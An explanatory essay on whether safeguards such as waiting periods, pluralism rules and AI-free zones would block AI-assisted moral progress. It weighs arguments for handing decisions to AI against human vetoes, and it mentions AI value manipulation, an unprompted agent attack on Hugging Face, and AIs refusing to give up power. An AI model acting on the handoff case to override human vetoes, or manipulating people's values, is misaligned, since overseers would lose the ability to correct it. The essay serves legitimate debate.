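# Whether safeguards for collective reflection would block AI-assisted moral progress

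## The safeguards, the AI help and what counts as moral progress

Collective reflection is the process by which societies revise their moral views, through argument, protest, voting, research, religious discussion and private talk. AI systems have begun to take part in it, so some people propose safeguards, which are rules or institutions meant to keep it free of distortion. Critics object that safeguards would also preserve a society's current prejudices and deny it better moral reasoning just when that reasoning became available.

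In an invented example, the ethics committee of a national parliament is considering a bill to bring farmed fish under an animal-protection law that now covers only mammals and birds. Its staff asked an AI system for the case in favour and received sixty pages containing a review of research on pain in fish, answers to the usual objections, and an argument, new to every member, that parliament's own reasons for protecting hens also apply to salmon. Several members changed their minds after reading it. The committee cannot vote yet, because a standing rule requires it to wait six months after receiving moral arguments written by AI.

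That wait is a slowdown, a deliberate delay in developing AI, deploying it, or acting on its moral advice. Committee staff must also get a second brief from a different company's AI system, and the two briefs together must argue both for and against the bill. This is a pluralism requirement, a rule that several moral views or several independently built AI systems must have a place in an AI's answers or in a decision. Finally, members must hold their last session before the vote with no AI in the room. This makes the session an AI-free zone, which a court could also create for a jury or a school for a classroom.

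A member who supports the bill can fairly question the wait, since the argument, if sound, is already sound, and the fish farms keep running in the meantime. Another member may feel uneasy about how quickly she came to support it, because she cannot tell whether she has learned something or was just talked into it by a very good persuader.

### The worry about corrupted values

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety, supports that unease with an argument that starts from a known weakness of machine learning. A program that classifies ordinary pictures well can fail badly on a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it, or on pictures unlike those in its training. Dai argues that human moral judgement probably has the same weakness, since it too works sensibly only within a limited range of situations. An AI that sincerely tries to help could push people outside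 that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral habits can adapt, or by searching for arguments that people find convincing and returning some that are wrong.

Ordinary training methods make the second danger worse. If a developer tries to improve a system's moral philosophy by having philosophers rate its arguments, the system learns to produce what philosophers find persuasive, which overlaps only partly with what is correct. Deliberate manipulation is a further problem, and it is easier to attempt than to guard against. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new value, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful argument, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

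Some AI researchers think the comparison with image classifiers is too pessimistic. They argue that people can reason explicitly as well as react, that people often notice when an argument conflicts with a gut feeling, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai accepts that reasoning and gut feeling can check each other, but he doubts that this would protect people against much stronger persuasion. He also points out that both can go wrong in the same direction, as they do in cults.

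The worry supports safeguards but also explains why they are hard to design. Someone who cut off all outside contact would be safe from manipulation but would stop learning from other people. A filter that screened messages for manipulation would have to predict how its user's views would have changed anyway, and it would classify an honest change of mind it had not predicted as a successful attack. The committee's rules have the same defect if they treat every rapid change of opinion as suspect.

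### Supplying arguments, mediating, deciding

So far the AI in the example has only supplied arguments and facts, and the members still do the judging. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, favours this arrangement in interviews excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). He would have AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create instructive new experiences, while people judge what is right and wrong. Critics can object that safeguards delay some arguments and keep others out entirely. This objection has little force against requiring a second brief, which gives members more to read, but it has some force against the six-month wait. An AI-free final session deprives members of little if they have already studied the briefs, whereas a ban on AI throughout the inquiry would have kept the hen argument from them unless a person had thought of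 it.

An AI could instead mediate. It could read submissions from fish farmers, animal-welfare groups and coastal towns, and draft a text they could all accept. A mediator works mostly with views that people already hold, so restricting it hinders agreement more than it hinders new moral ideas. The objection that safeguards block moral progress is therefore weaker here, and the mediator itself can even hold progress back. Because fish can't make submissions, a mediator that gives weight only to the parties present could produce a settlement that is fair to those parties but does nothing for the fish.

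Parliament could also let the AI decide. Forethought, a research organisation, defends the general idea of handing consequential decisions to AI systems, arguing that they would decide much better than people. If that is true, the objection to safeguards is strongest here, because each human veto would let people overrule a better judge. But the worry about corrupted values is also strongest here, because an error in the AI's values would pass into law with no one in a position to stop it. MacAskill imagines people telling obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He calls this "quite a reckless thing to do", although he has sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. He leaves room for people to transfer decisions gradually, perhaps over a very long time.

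### What would count as progress

Whether the wait blocks moral progress depends on whether the bill would be progress. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), a book-length theory of moral progress, Sauer defines it as things getting better, morally speaking. He warns against building one's favourite moral claims into the definition. His example is the philosopher Ruth Macklin, who proposed that a society has progressed further than another if it tolerates less human suffering and gives more recognition to human dignity. Sauer agrees that both are improvements, but he wants people to argue for them as moral claims rather than treat them as true by definition. The fish bill supports his warning, because Macklin's two principles mention only human beings, and a committee that adopted them as its definition would have ruled out the bill as a case of progress before hearing any evidence.

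A society can make progress in its moral beliefs, its moral reasoning or its conduct, often in one without the others. Parliament might pass the right law because of a bad argument, reason carefully but reach the wrong view about fish, or pass the right law and never enforce it. Sauer also distinguishes adopting better values from living up to values one already has. Like the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, he suspects that the second is much more common. The hen argument is an example of the second, since parliament would be applying an accepted reason consistently rather than adopting a new principle.

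Philosophers disagree about how much of this counts as moral progress. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell suggest that better moral concepts and better reasoning are gains in knowledge, and become moral progress only if they lead to better conduct, motives or virtues. They also think human moral capacities must play a part. If a natural change in the environment wiped out many infectious diseases, they would call it a great improvement but not moral progress. Sauer prefers a broader notion that includes any morally welcome social change, partly because in practice such improvements nearly always involve some human cooperation.

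If an automated system improved conditions on fish farms while nobody's views about fish changed, Sauer could easily count that as moral progress. On Buchanan and Powell's account, it is doubtful that the change would count, unless the people who set up the system did so for moral reasons. Anyone who shares Buchanan and Powell's view will see less loss in a rule that reserves moral decisions for people, because on that view a change is moral progress partly because people bring it about through their own moral capacities.

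### Judges who share the errors of their time

Some changes look like clear moral progress, and Sauer lists the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and the end of foot-binding and duelling. He counts animal rights among the contested cases, though he remarks that perhaps everyone should accept them. But even the clear cases are easier to judge in hindsight. MacAskill's standard example is Aristotle, a brilliant man with serious moral commitments, who thought slavery was justified because some people could not have good lives without it. People today probably make moral errors as serious as his.

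Buchanan and Powell conclude that any account of moral progress should be provisional. People have often been wrong about morality, and psychologists keep documenting the biases and motivated reasoning that help explain why. Nothing suggests that the current generation is free of them. Buchanan and Powell also argue for modesty on moral grounds, because people have committed many crimes in the name of progress.

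Their point does not depend on what one takes moral truth to be. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. By "better" they can mean closer to those facts, but they have no reason to believe that people today can see all of them. Constructivists hold that valid norms are those that an idealised process of reasoning would produce. Actual reasoning always falls short of that process, and people can only guess by how much. Sauer, an anti-realist, thinks talk of progress makes sense without independent moral facts. Realists often argue that societies converge on shared values over time and that moral facts best explain the convergence. Sauer replies that societies largely agreed on basic values from the start, so there is no convergence to explain. On a view like his, "better" can mean that a society understands its existing values more deeply or solves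 its problems more successfully by applying them. People can be mistaken about this too, since they may misread their own values or overlook whom a problem affects.

Inequality makes such mistakes predictable. Buchanan and Powell retell a letter by an aristocratic woman in France before the revolution, which Alexis de Tocqueville quoted. She writes as a loving grandmother, then mentions in passing that the authorities have tortured one of her neighbours to death for a tax protest and hanged others. She approves of the example this sets. Unjust arrangements can also produce evidence that seems to justify them. If a society bars women from all but the most basic schooling because it thinks they lack ability, they get little chance to show that they have it. So a society may need to reduce an injustice somewhat before most of its members can recognise it as one.

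This is awkward for defenders of the six-month wait. More time under unchanged conditions may just give old biases more time to work. Buchanan and Powell do, however, name conditions under which moral judgement should be more reliable:

- people have good factual information, including about the consequences of following a norm;
- deliberation does not exclude other points of view, and people take part on equal terms;
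- people know how norms have changed before and what the alternatives are;
- there are measures against predictable sources of bias.

A committee can check most of these without first knowing the right answer about fish. If the six months are spent hearing from marine biologists and farm workers, the wait has a purpose that people can examine.

Sauer would object to the caution behind the rule. He thinks that asking whether every new proposal is really progress leads people to imagine how it might go wrong, and wrongly suggests that a society can never undo a change. He would have societies try new norms, keep those that work and drop the rest. This is a strong argument for passing the fish bill soon, since a later parliament can repeal it, but not for taking steps that can't be reversed.

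### Lock-in and the long reflection

Lock-in means that one set of values or beliefs has become dominant and very hard to revise. Ordinary laws rarely cause it, but AI systems built to enforce one generation's values indefinitely might. People could even cause lock-in while trying to protect themselves, if they asked AI systems to guard their values against change and the systems could not distinguish corruption from learning.

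MacAskill's answer to the danger is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, once it has made itself safe from catastrophe, debates what is of value before taking irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. He wants to "have as little locked in as possible", as MichaelA records, and would commit people in advance only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more empathy, better knowledge of the world and more time. He has since used the word viatopia for a related aim, a state from which society can still reach very good futures. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths of "centuries (or more)" from Toby Ord, tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill.

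Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson object to the idea's first step, which is to remove nearly all risk of catastrophe. They argue that this would probably require humanity to make large and irreversible choices about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are among the choices the reflection was supposed to inform. Lukas Gloor, a writer on the ethics of suffering, argues that if wise and open-minded people end up in control of the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided. An argument for preserving their freedom to reflect therefore helps least in the most worrying cases, where control is lost before anyone has reflected.

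The long reflection matters to the dispute about safeguards mainly because of its purpose. Its supporters want delay because they expect present morality to contain grave errors and want future people to be able to correct them. A delay that made those errors harder to correct would fail by their own standard.

### The slowdowns urged in 2026

The best-known recent calls to slow AI down had a different purpose. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They feared that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and they wanted to be able to slow research to allow time for security measures and oversight. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's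 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, overstated this a little by reporting the letter for CNN as a plea to slow development. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

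Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and had signed the letter, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without instructions to do so. He wanted the extra time for safety work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises this work as including aligning models with human values, studying what happens inside them and testing them. Amodei also welcomed more time for public deliberation as an additional benefit. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what the time was for, and the invented committee should likewise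 explain to its impatient members what its extra time is for.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors by themselves), and pacing. He still considered halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. None of the five principles would require a parliament to wait before acting on an AI's moral argument. Someone can therefore support all five and reject the committee's six-month rule, or accept that rule and oppose the speed limits.

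## The argument that human control blocks the most needed corrections

In the invented parliament, the AI system writes briefs and the members vote. A critic could accept that arrangement today and still object to making it permanent. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the fullest recent case for that objection in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues for handoff, which means giving AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions rather than only consulting them. These AIs would think hard about moral questions and change their values when they found good arguments for doing so. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics and animal welfare and wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. The essay was a personal guest post, so the position is his and not Forethought's.

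His case against lasting human control has five steps:

1. Nearly every past society did grave wrong without recognising it.
2. Present societies probably do so too.
3. AI systems could become better than people at working out what is right, and more willing to do it.
4. People generally ignore moral advice they dislike, even when they have good reason to trust its source.
5. Rules that keep people in charge will therefore keep many errors in place, especially those that people least want to give up.

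Someone can accept the first two steps and reject the conclusion, because a society can be badly wrong and still have no better source of advice. The conclusion also depends on the claims about AI ability and ignored advice.

### The induction from past error

The first two steps come from Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), a philosophy paper addressed mainly to readers who believe in objective moral facts. Bentham's Bulldog quotes its challenge to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people over race, gender or religion, start needless wars or approve of torture. He adds that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first to avoid going massively wrong. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, he wrote that he believes such a catastrophe is possible mostly because he thinks factory farming is one.

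Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He thinks the people responsible have often been sincere, though he admits that he is no historian and that this is largely his impression. The Romans called themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, while they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. They recognised the progress they had made but not how much more they needed, and Williams thinks we are in the same position. His parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious.

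His second argument does not depend on history. A society can go wrong about who has moral standing, what harms them, how severely to punish, how much to give the poor, or what it owes to future people, and on most of these questions it can err in either direction. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that current practice is not catastrophic. The chance that none of the 15 practices is catastrophic is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is.

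The figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent. The chance of catastrophe would be only 5 per cent if a single underlying mistake would make all 15 practices catastrophic together, but 75 per cent if no two could be catastrophic at once. Williams thinks many real cases exclude each other. For example, a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He regards his estimate as conservative partly for that reason.

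A defender of human control can answer that people later recognised every wrong in the historical argument without an AI overruling them, although correction was slow and victims suffered because of the delay. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that societies moved away from slavery and discrimination partly because the people they wronged protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens cannot do that, and a developer could design digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) never to complain. Past self-correction is therefore weak evidence that people will recognise wrongs whose victims don't protest.

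The same essay warns that we should expect history to look like improvement, because we judge past values by present ones, which the past produced. This is more damaging to someone who expects progress to continue by itself than to Williams, because values that are partly an accident of history are less likely to be right. But it is also a problem for advocates of handoff, because if an AI reached values very different from ours, we would have no neutral position from which to call the difference an improvement.

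Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) accepts Williams's worry but questions what follows from it. If we could be gravely wrong in any direction, we could also be wrong about the remedies. Open competition among moral ideas might spread mistakes that people are prone to make, and a society that changes quickly can follow moral revolutionaries into disaster. Arguably, people wrote values into constitutions to guard against this. If instead some moral beliefs are secure enough to guide reform, people will use them to test and restrain each new proposal, making reform more cautious than Williams wants. The same dilemma applies to handoff. An AI with full authority could change a society faster than any revolutionary, so anyone who cites deep moral uncertainty as a reason to trust it needs a separate reason to think its changes will be good.

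Williams himself does not propose handoff. He wants faster intellectual progress, including in the sciences that tell us which creatures are conscious, and he thinks the stakes justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. He also wants laws that later generations can change easily. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. He argues that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong. He recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. Both a permanent ban on AI advice and an irreversible handoff would conflict with his view that later generations should be able to change course.

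### Advice that people ignore

Bentham's Bulldog uses wild animals and digital minds to show which errors would survive if AI systems only gave advice. He claims that almost every sentient being is a wild animal, yet most decisions give these animals no weight. His argument about digital minds works even if they are unlikely. If they are possible, people could create so many that they would account for nearly all expected future welfare, and a society that ignored their interests might cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. He predicts that if a superintelligent AI explained the importance of wild animal suffering, most people would not care much. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change their behaviour.

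Readers of the essay on Forethought's site disputed how many minds would be built. One thought developers might build a few very large minds instead of many small ones. Bentham's Bulldog replied that even a small chance of mass production is enough to support his conclusion, because it would create so many minds.

Forethought's earlier essay on convergence gives more careful reasons to expect people to ignore moral advice from AI. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken, and people may treat AI advisers the same way. Someone might suspect that after long ethical reflection she could no longer justify spending more on her partner than on a stranger, and still buy her partner a birthday present. MacAskill and his co-author also see weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic, since billionaires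 give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent real return.

They also see a problem even if the AI has found the moral truth. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may prefer not to learn truths that would require them to give something up. If it doesn't, they may learn these truths and act as before. The authors allow that the outcome is less certain when an AI has time to explain the reasons to someone.

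Wild animal suffering is an awkward example for this step because, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, most people have never thought about it. Their present indifference is therefore little evidence of how they would respond if a source they trusted patiently explained the issue.

### The selection argument

Bentham's Bulldog makes a further argument that depends less on past indifference. Societies tend to adopt the moral changes they least oppose, so the corrections that remain are the ones people resist. A good moral adviser would recommend those corrections, so its most radical advice would go most strongly against human preferences. Humans with a veto would block that advice more often than any other.

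If this is right, a high rate of agreement between people and their AI advisers would be little evidence that people accept the most needed corrections. A parliament might accept 95 of an AI's 100 recommendations and reject the only five that required it to give up something it valued. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* reports that people care more about family, friends and fellow nationals than about outsiders, who by almost any definition include animals and digital minds. One would therefore expect people to resist most strongly the corrections that favor outsiders over the people they care about more.

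The corrections that people resist most are not necessarily the most needed. Sometimes the resistance comes from people who benefit from a wrong, in which case a great wrong may also be the hardest to correct. At other times, people resist a proposal because it is terrible. Unadopted proposals include both kinds, and a human veto blocks some of each.

Whether a human veto is worth having depends on how much harm wrong recommendations do and how well people's dislike identifies them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations that people strongly dislike, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Each right one is a gain of 1, and each wrong one is a loss of c. Following all of them gives 90 − 10c. If people use a veto clumsily, blocking half of the right recommendations and nine of the ten wrong ones, the result is 45 − c. The veto blocks 45 good corrections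 but is still worth having if c is greater than 5, meaning that a wrong step does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good. The loss may well be smaller than that for decisions a later parliament can reverse. It could be far larger for irreversible steps or drastic intervention in poorly understood ecosystems. If people's dislike were unrelated to which recommendations were wrong, the veto would block right and wrong ones at the same rate and would make things worse whenever the AI's advice was good on balance.

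The selection argument also creates a difficulty for handoff, because the people who would veto an unwelcome correction would also have to agree to give up the veto. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already accept handing the future to later generations whose values will differ from theirs, and that a chief executive may pass control to a more capable successor despite some disagreement. Rival groups might also agree to let AI decide because each expects to be proved right. Such agreements are possible, since someone can support an independent court while disliking many of its rulings. Still, people who knew the AI planned to overturn their way of life would have more reason to refuse than voters choosing judges.

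People would start selecting conclusions even earlier, while companies were building the AI. One topic listed in the notes to a Forethought podcast with the essay's author is the danger that people will select against moral conclusions that look weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. A company that trained its system to avoid such conclusions would be vetoing them before the system gave any advice, and removing the later human veto would not bring them back.

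### The chess veto

Bentham's Bulldog compares human control to letting an amateur veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Carlsen is usually right when the two disagree, so the veto makes his side weaker. For a time, a human working with a chess program could beat a stronger program playing alone. Bentham's Bulldog expects a similar period with AI, followed by one in which human intervention only does harm.

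The chess analogy relies on everyone being able to see who plays better. The rules define a win, players compete in thousands of games, and the champion and the amateur want the same result. Ethics has no agreed result for scoring decisions, so if an AI and a parliament disagree about how to treat fish, the disagreement does not show which of them has better moral judgment.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes much of this in a companion piece, *Can AI do philosophy?*, where he writes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. He gives "maybe 60% odds" that people could ever build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models below PhD students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. He is more confident in the weaker claim that AIs would probably come closer to the right answers than people do.

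He has two main proposals for filling the gap. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning instead of their conclusions, and the best AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. In the other, which comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would build several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simple theories. They would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where people can check the answers, and then ask those systems about ethics.

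Shulman's plan supplies some of the scoring that the chess analogy lacks, but only in neighbouring subjects. Bentham's Bulldog admits that methods that work well for checkable questions may be wrong for moral questions, where the result may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He also admits that repeated grading might produce equally skilled Kantians and utilitarians who never agree. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted on the podcast that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to, according to Forethought's notes.

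Past moral errors suggest that our society probably has serious blind spots, and the philosophers who would grade its AIs probably have them too, which makes the grading harder still. If an Athenian academy had relied on Aristotle to judge the reasoning of AI advisers, it might have approved one that defended slavery skilfully. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that AIs will avoid common human biases, such as failing to grasp the size of a problem. But he also expects them to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and counts this in their favour.

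A veto on moral change can also do more harm than a veto in chess, which strengthens his argument. If the amateur forbids a move, Carlsen plays a different one, often nearly as good. But a parliament that rejects a reform leaves the existing practice in place, and if that practice is a grave wrong, its victims go on suffering.

People also disagree about what would make the future good. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, and a future run by AI successors might seem empty however carefully they reflected. Someone who holds that view would keep the human veto even if the AI made better decisions by its own standards. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it produces, and notes that voters already leave most decisions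 to representatives. But voters can remove those representatives at the next election, which is part of why they accept the arrangement. He also suggests a compromise in which people control the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of space. People would then keep their veto over the solar system, so any wrongs they commit there would also persist.

### What he wants before handoff

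Bentham's Bulldog is mainly arguing about whether to hand off, not when, and he sets demanding conditions for it:

- strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden plans against people, from consistently good behaviour when they could misbehave or from studying how they work inside;
- skill in philosophy, and a real interest in finding moral truths, including some that people do not accept;
- willingness to revise their own values instead of locking them in;
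- stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current AIs lack;
- enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and immense superiority over people before AIs take most of them;
- a record of good decisions at low stakes, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

If handoff came early, he would ideally include a legal procedure for people to take back control. This is in tension with the selection argument, because people would be most likely to use the procedure when the AI made a correction they hated. The power to reverse handoff would therefore be a delayed veto. Making handoff irreversible would remove that veto, but also the chance to recover from a mistake. An AI critique of the essay, which a reader requested and posted on Forethought's site, includes the reasonable objection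 that no legal procedure could force far more intelligent AIs to give up power once they controlled the infrastructure.

Another reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would ever correct them. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that pursue what is right even where people disagree, so agreement with people cannot be the test of alignment. But an AI that rejects a common moral belief may have noticed an error or may have bad values, and it is hard to tell which. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses how to test both alignment and capability before relying on AI systems, but acknowledges that it gives no clear picture of exactly what deferring to them requires.

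A slowdown is still justified under these conditions if developers use the time to meet them, since establishing a record of good decisions requires waiting to see how the decisions turn out. The committee's six-month wait has less support, because members who read an argument and vote on it are already making the decision in consultation with AI, as he recommends, rather than handing it over.

He himself proposes a strict pluralism requirement to stop one company or government from seizing power through its AI. He suggests that governments might transfer authority only if the leading models from several companies agree on the plan, while human and AI investigators check for collusion. A reader objected that whoever controls the AIs could make them virtuous, wait until they held power and then rewrite them. Using several separately built systems would make that harder, though a conspiracy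 could still compromise them all. But requiring unanimity gives every participating AI a veto. The selection argument therefore applies here too, since only plans that none of the systems strongly opposes will pass.

His conditions support AI-free zones the least, but these zones have one use during testing. Dai's worry about philosophers' ratings also applies to these grades, which would be more reliable if the philosophers judged each argument on their own before discussing it with the AI that made it.

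Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term measures to prevent handoff because he thinks they make it less likely ever to happen. He specifies in a footnote that he means efforts to make it harder for AI to make government decisions, not limits on profit-seeking AIs that run private firms. A ban on AI authority could include an exit condition, meaning a date, finding or vote that ends a safeguard or forces its review. The ban might end when independent testers found that the AIs met his requirements, but people would still choose the testers and decide whether to believe them. Williams's sunset clause would help only a little, since people who feared what the AI would do could keep renewing the ban.

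## The argument that delay is costly and weakens reasoning

Other objections to slowdowns would hold even if AI systems never became better moral judges than people. Some critics think that a society that stops changing in order to reflect will reflect badly. Others object that people would suffer during the wait. Most of these critics are discussing the long reflection, which would involve centuries or millennia of debate, and only some of their points apply to a six-month rule.

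### Thinking without practical tests

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) makes the fullest case that stagnation harms reasoning. Larks, who posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote it as a red-team exercise, a deliberate search for ways a plan could fail.

The argument starts from the claim that practical pressures improve people's thinking. Hunters with wildly wrong beliefs about their prey go hungry, war has favoured groups that understood the world, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. These pressures give people information and a reason to use it, and they weed out some of those who won't. Larks mentions Japan, which isolated itself for centuries but, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance by doing so.

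Someone could object that none of this teaches morality, because a society that is wrong about the ethics of fish gets no feedback as clear as a bridge collapsing. Larks replies that some moral questions depend partly on facts, such as what happens to people when they are free to make their own choices, but puts more weight on the habits of mind people learn from practical work, such as following a chain of reasoning and taking new arguments seriously. Larks argues that a society that respects engineers will respect logic, even if the engineers never do any philosophy.

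Larks borrows Richard Dawkins's idea that beliefs spread somewhat as genes do. A belief can spread because it helps the people who hold it to survive and prosper. It can also spread because it is fun to believe, makes believers look good, helps them demand resources as a group, or portrays doubters as wicked. In a world with little war, a limit on population and no new territory, helping people prosper would matter much less to a belief's success, while being catchy or flattering would matter just as much as before. People would still try to choose their beliefs for good reasons, but there would be less to counteract the bad ones.

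The last step concerns growth. While an economy grows, most people can become better off without taking from anyone else. Once growth stops, one group can gain only at another's expense, and people put their effort into political manoeuvring. Moral appeals are useful in these disputes, so each side has a motive to argue that it deserves a larger share, and it knows that conclusion before it starts to reason.

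Larks's main present-day example is that "woke" ideas have become more firmly established in universities than in private business. Larks attributes this to academics depending on their colleagues' good opinion, whereas investors and employers care much more about results. Larks offers no measurements, and a reader who thinks some of those ideas are correct could conclude instead that academics noticed injustices that firms had no financial reason to notice. Profit is also a poor test of moral beliefs, since a fish farmer can learn from his profits that his feed is too expensive but not whether his fish are suffering.

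Practical tests mostly select against beliefs that harm the people who hold them. The wrongs on Williams's list mostly harmed other people, and the societies that committed them often did well. Rome, for example, kept slaves and ruled the Mediterranean for centuries. So competition may improve factual knowledge and habits of reasoning, both of which help moral judgement, without favouring just societies over unjust ones.

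Larks considers the protections in MacAskill's plan for the long reflection. MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. Larks thinks this misses subtler faults, such as a researcher rerunning an analysis until it gives the wanted answer, or a person avoiding a thought because friends would disapprove of it. MacAskill would also let people migrate fairly freely, so that they could leave worse societies for better ones. Larks agrees that moving is strong evidence of what people prefer, because they give up so much to do it. But a society can be pleasant to live in because it takes resources from its neighbours. MacAskill also wants to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest, so the most attractive country might have to close its borders.

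The strength of this argument depends on whether the long reflection would stop growth, which Larks admits is not entirely clear. A ban on settling other star systems would eventually limit resources, and Larks chose the harsher reading because future generations might choose it too if nobody objected. If trade, science and elections continue during the reflection, most of the argument no longer applies.

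Competition would continue under the slowdowns that people now propose. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries, which would leave plenty of competition. The delay would last less than fourteen years.

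One part of Larks's argument does apply to the invented parliament. Nobody learns how a fish welfare law works in practice while parliament waits to pass it, and Sauer wants societies to learn about norms by trying them. The committee could get some of that feedback by asking a few farms to follow the proposed rules during the six months and report what happened.

### Reflection without urgent causes

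Lukas Gloor, commenting on Larks's post, suggests that a long reflection would also change which values people form. He thinks many people became dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. A long reflection would begin only after humanity had dealt with its most serious problems or put them on hold. With no poverty to relieve and no factory farms to close, moral thinking might feel less like a mission than like writing the novel one had always meant to write, and fewer people would build their lives around a cause. Gloor considers this neither good nor bad in itself.

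He is similarly undecided about competition. People who no longer needed to show off their intelligence or loyalty might think more carefully, but they might also drift towards extreme values they could never live by under everyday pressures.

Gloor is speculating, but his comment points to an awkward choice for defenders of delay. If a parliament waits while the fish farms keep running, the cause stays urgent but the fish continue to suffer. If people close the farms first and reflect afterwards, the fish are spared, but the people reflecting may never have seen a farm.

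Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that philosophers work best at a distance from events. Hopes for the long reflection assume that circumstances can only spoil philosophy, as life in a slave society spoiled Aristotle's. Stocker's counterexample is Thucydides, who wanted to write a history of permanent value and could not have done so without living in a particular place and time. Philosophers in the long reflection would also live in particular circumstances. If humanity had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI minds, these philosophers might defend that as blindly as Aristotle defended slavery.

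Wei Dai also doubts that more time is enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he argues that people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate, strongly driven by status and mostly unaware of how bad they are. He still wants to delay very powerful technologies, because people have made progress on these faults over a very long time and might continue to. He calls that progress mysterious. If its causes are unknown, nobody can be sure which conditions a slowdown must preserve, and Larks could be right that they include competition and growth.

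### What it would take to stop change

*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) begins by arguing that irreversible change is common. Many small choices shift together, along with people's expectations and desires, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such change for centuries would require governments to control a large part of ordinary life, whereas preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires them to stop only a few exceptional events. Hanson, an economist, thinks this control would need coordination strong and intrusive enough to be called world government.

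He also expects people to get used to the long reflection. After long enough, many would see a static world of debate as the right way to live. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and it might last forever. The reflection would then have caused the lock-in that its supporters wanted to avoid.

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of those supporters, replies in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that Hanson is attacking a straw man. He writes that neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They would delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and allow each one once people had found a low-risk version or established that the risk was unavoidable. Ord would not set up a formal structure for the debate, because philosophy has advanced for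 three thousand years without one and he worries that a formal process could get stuck.

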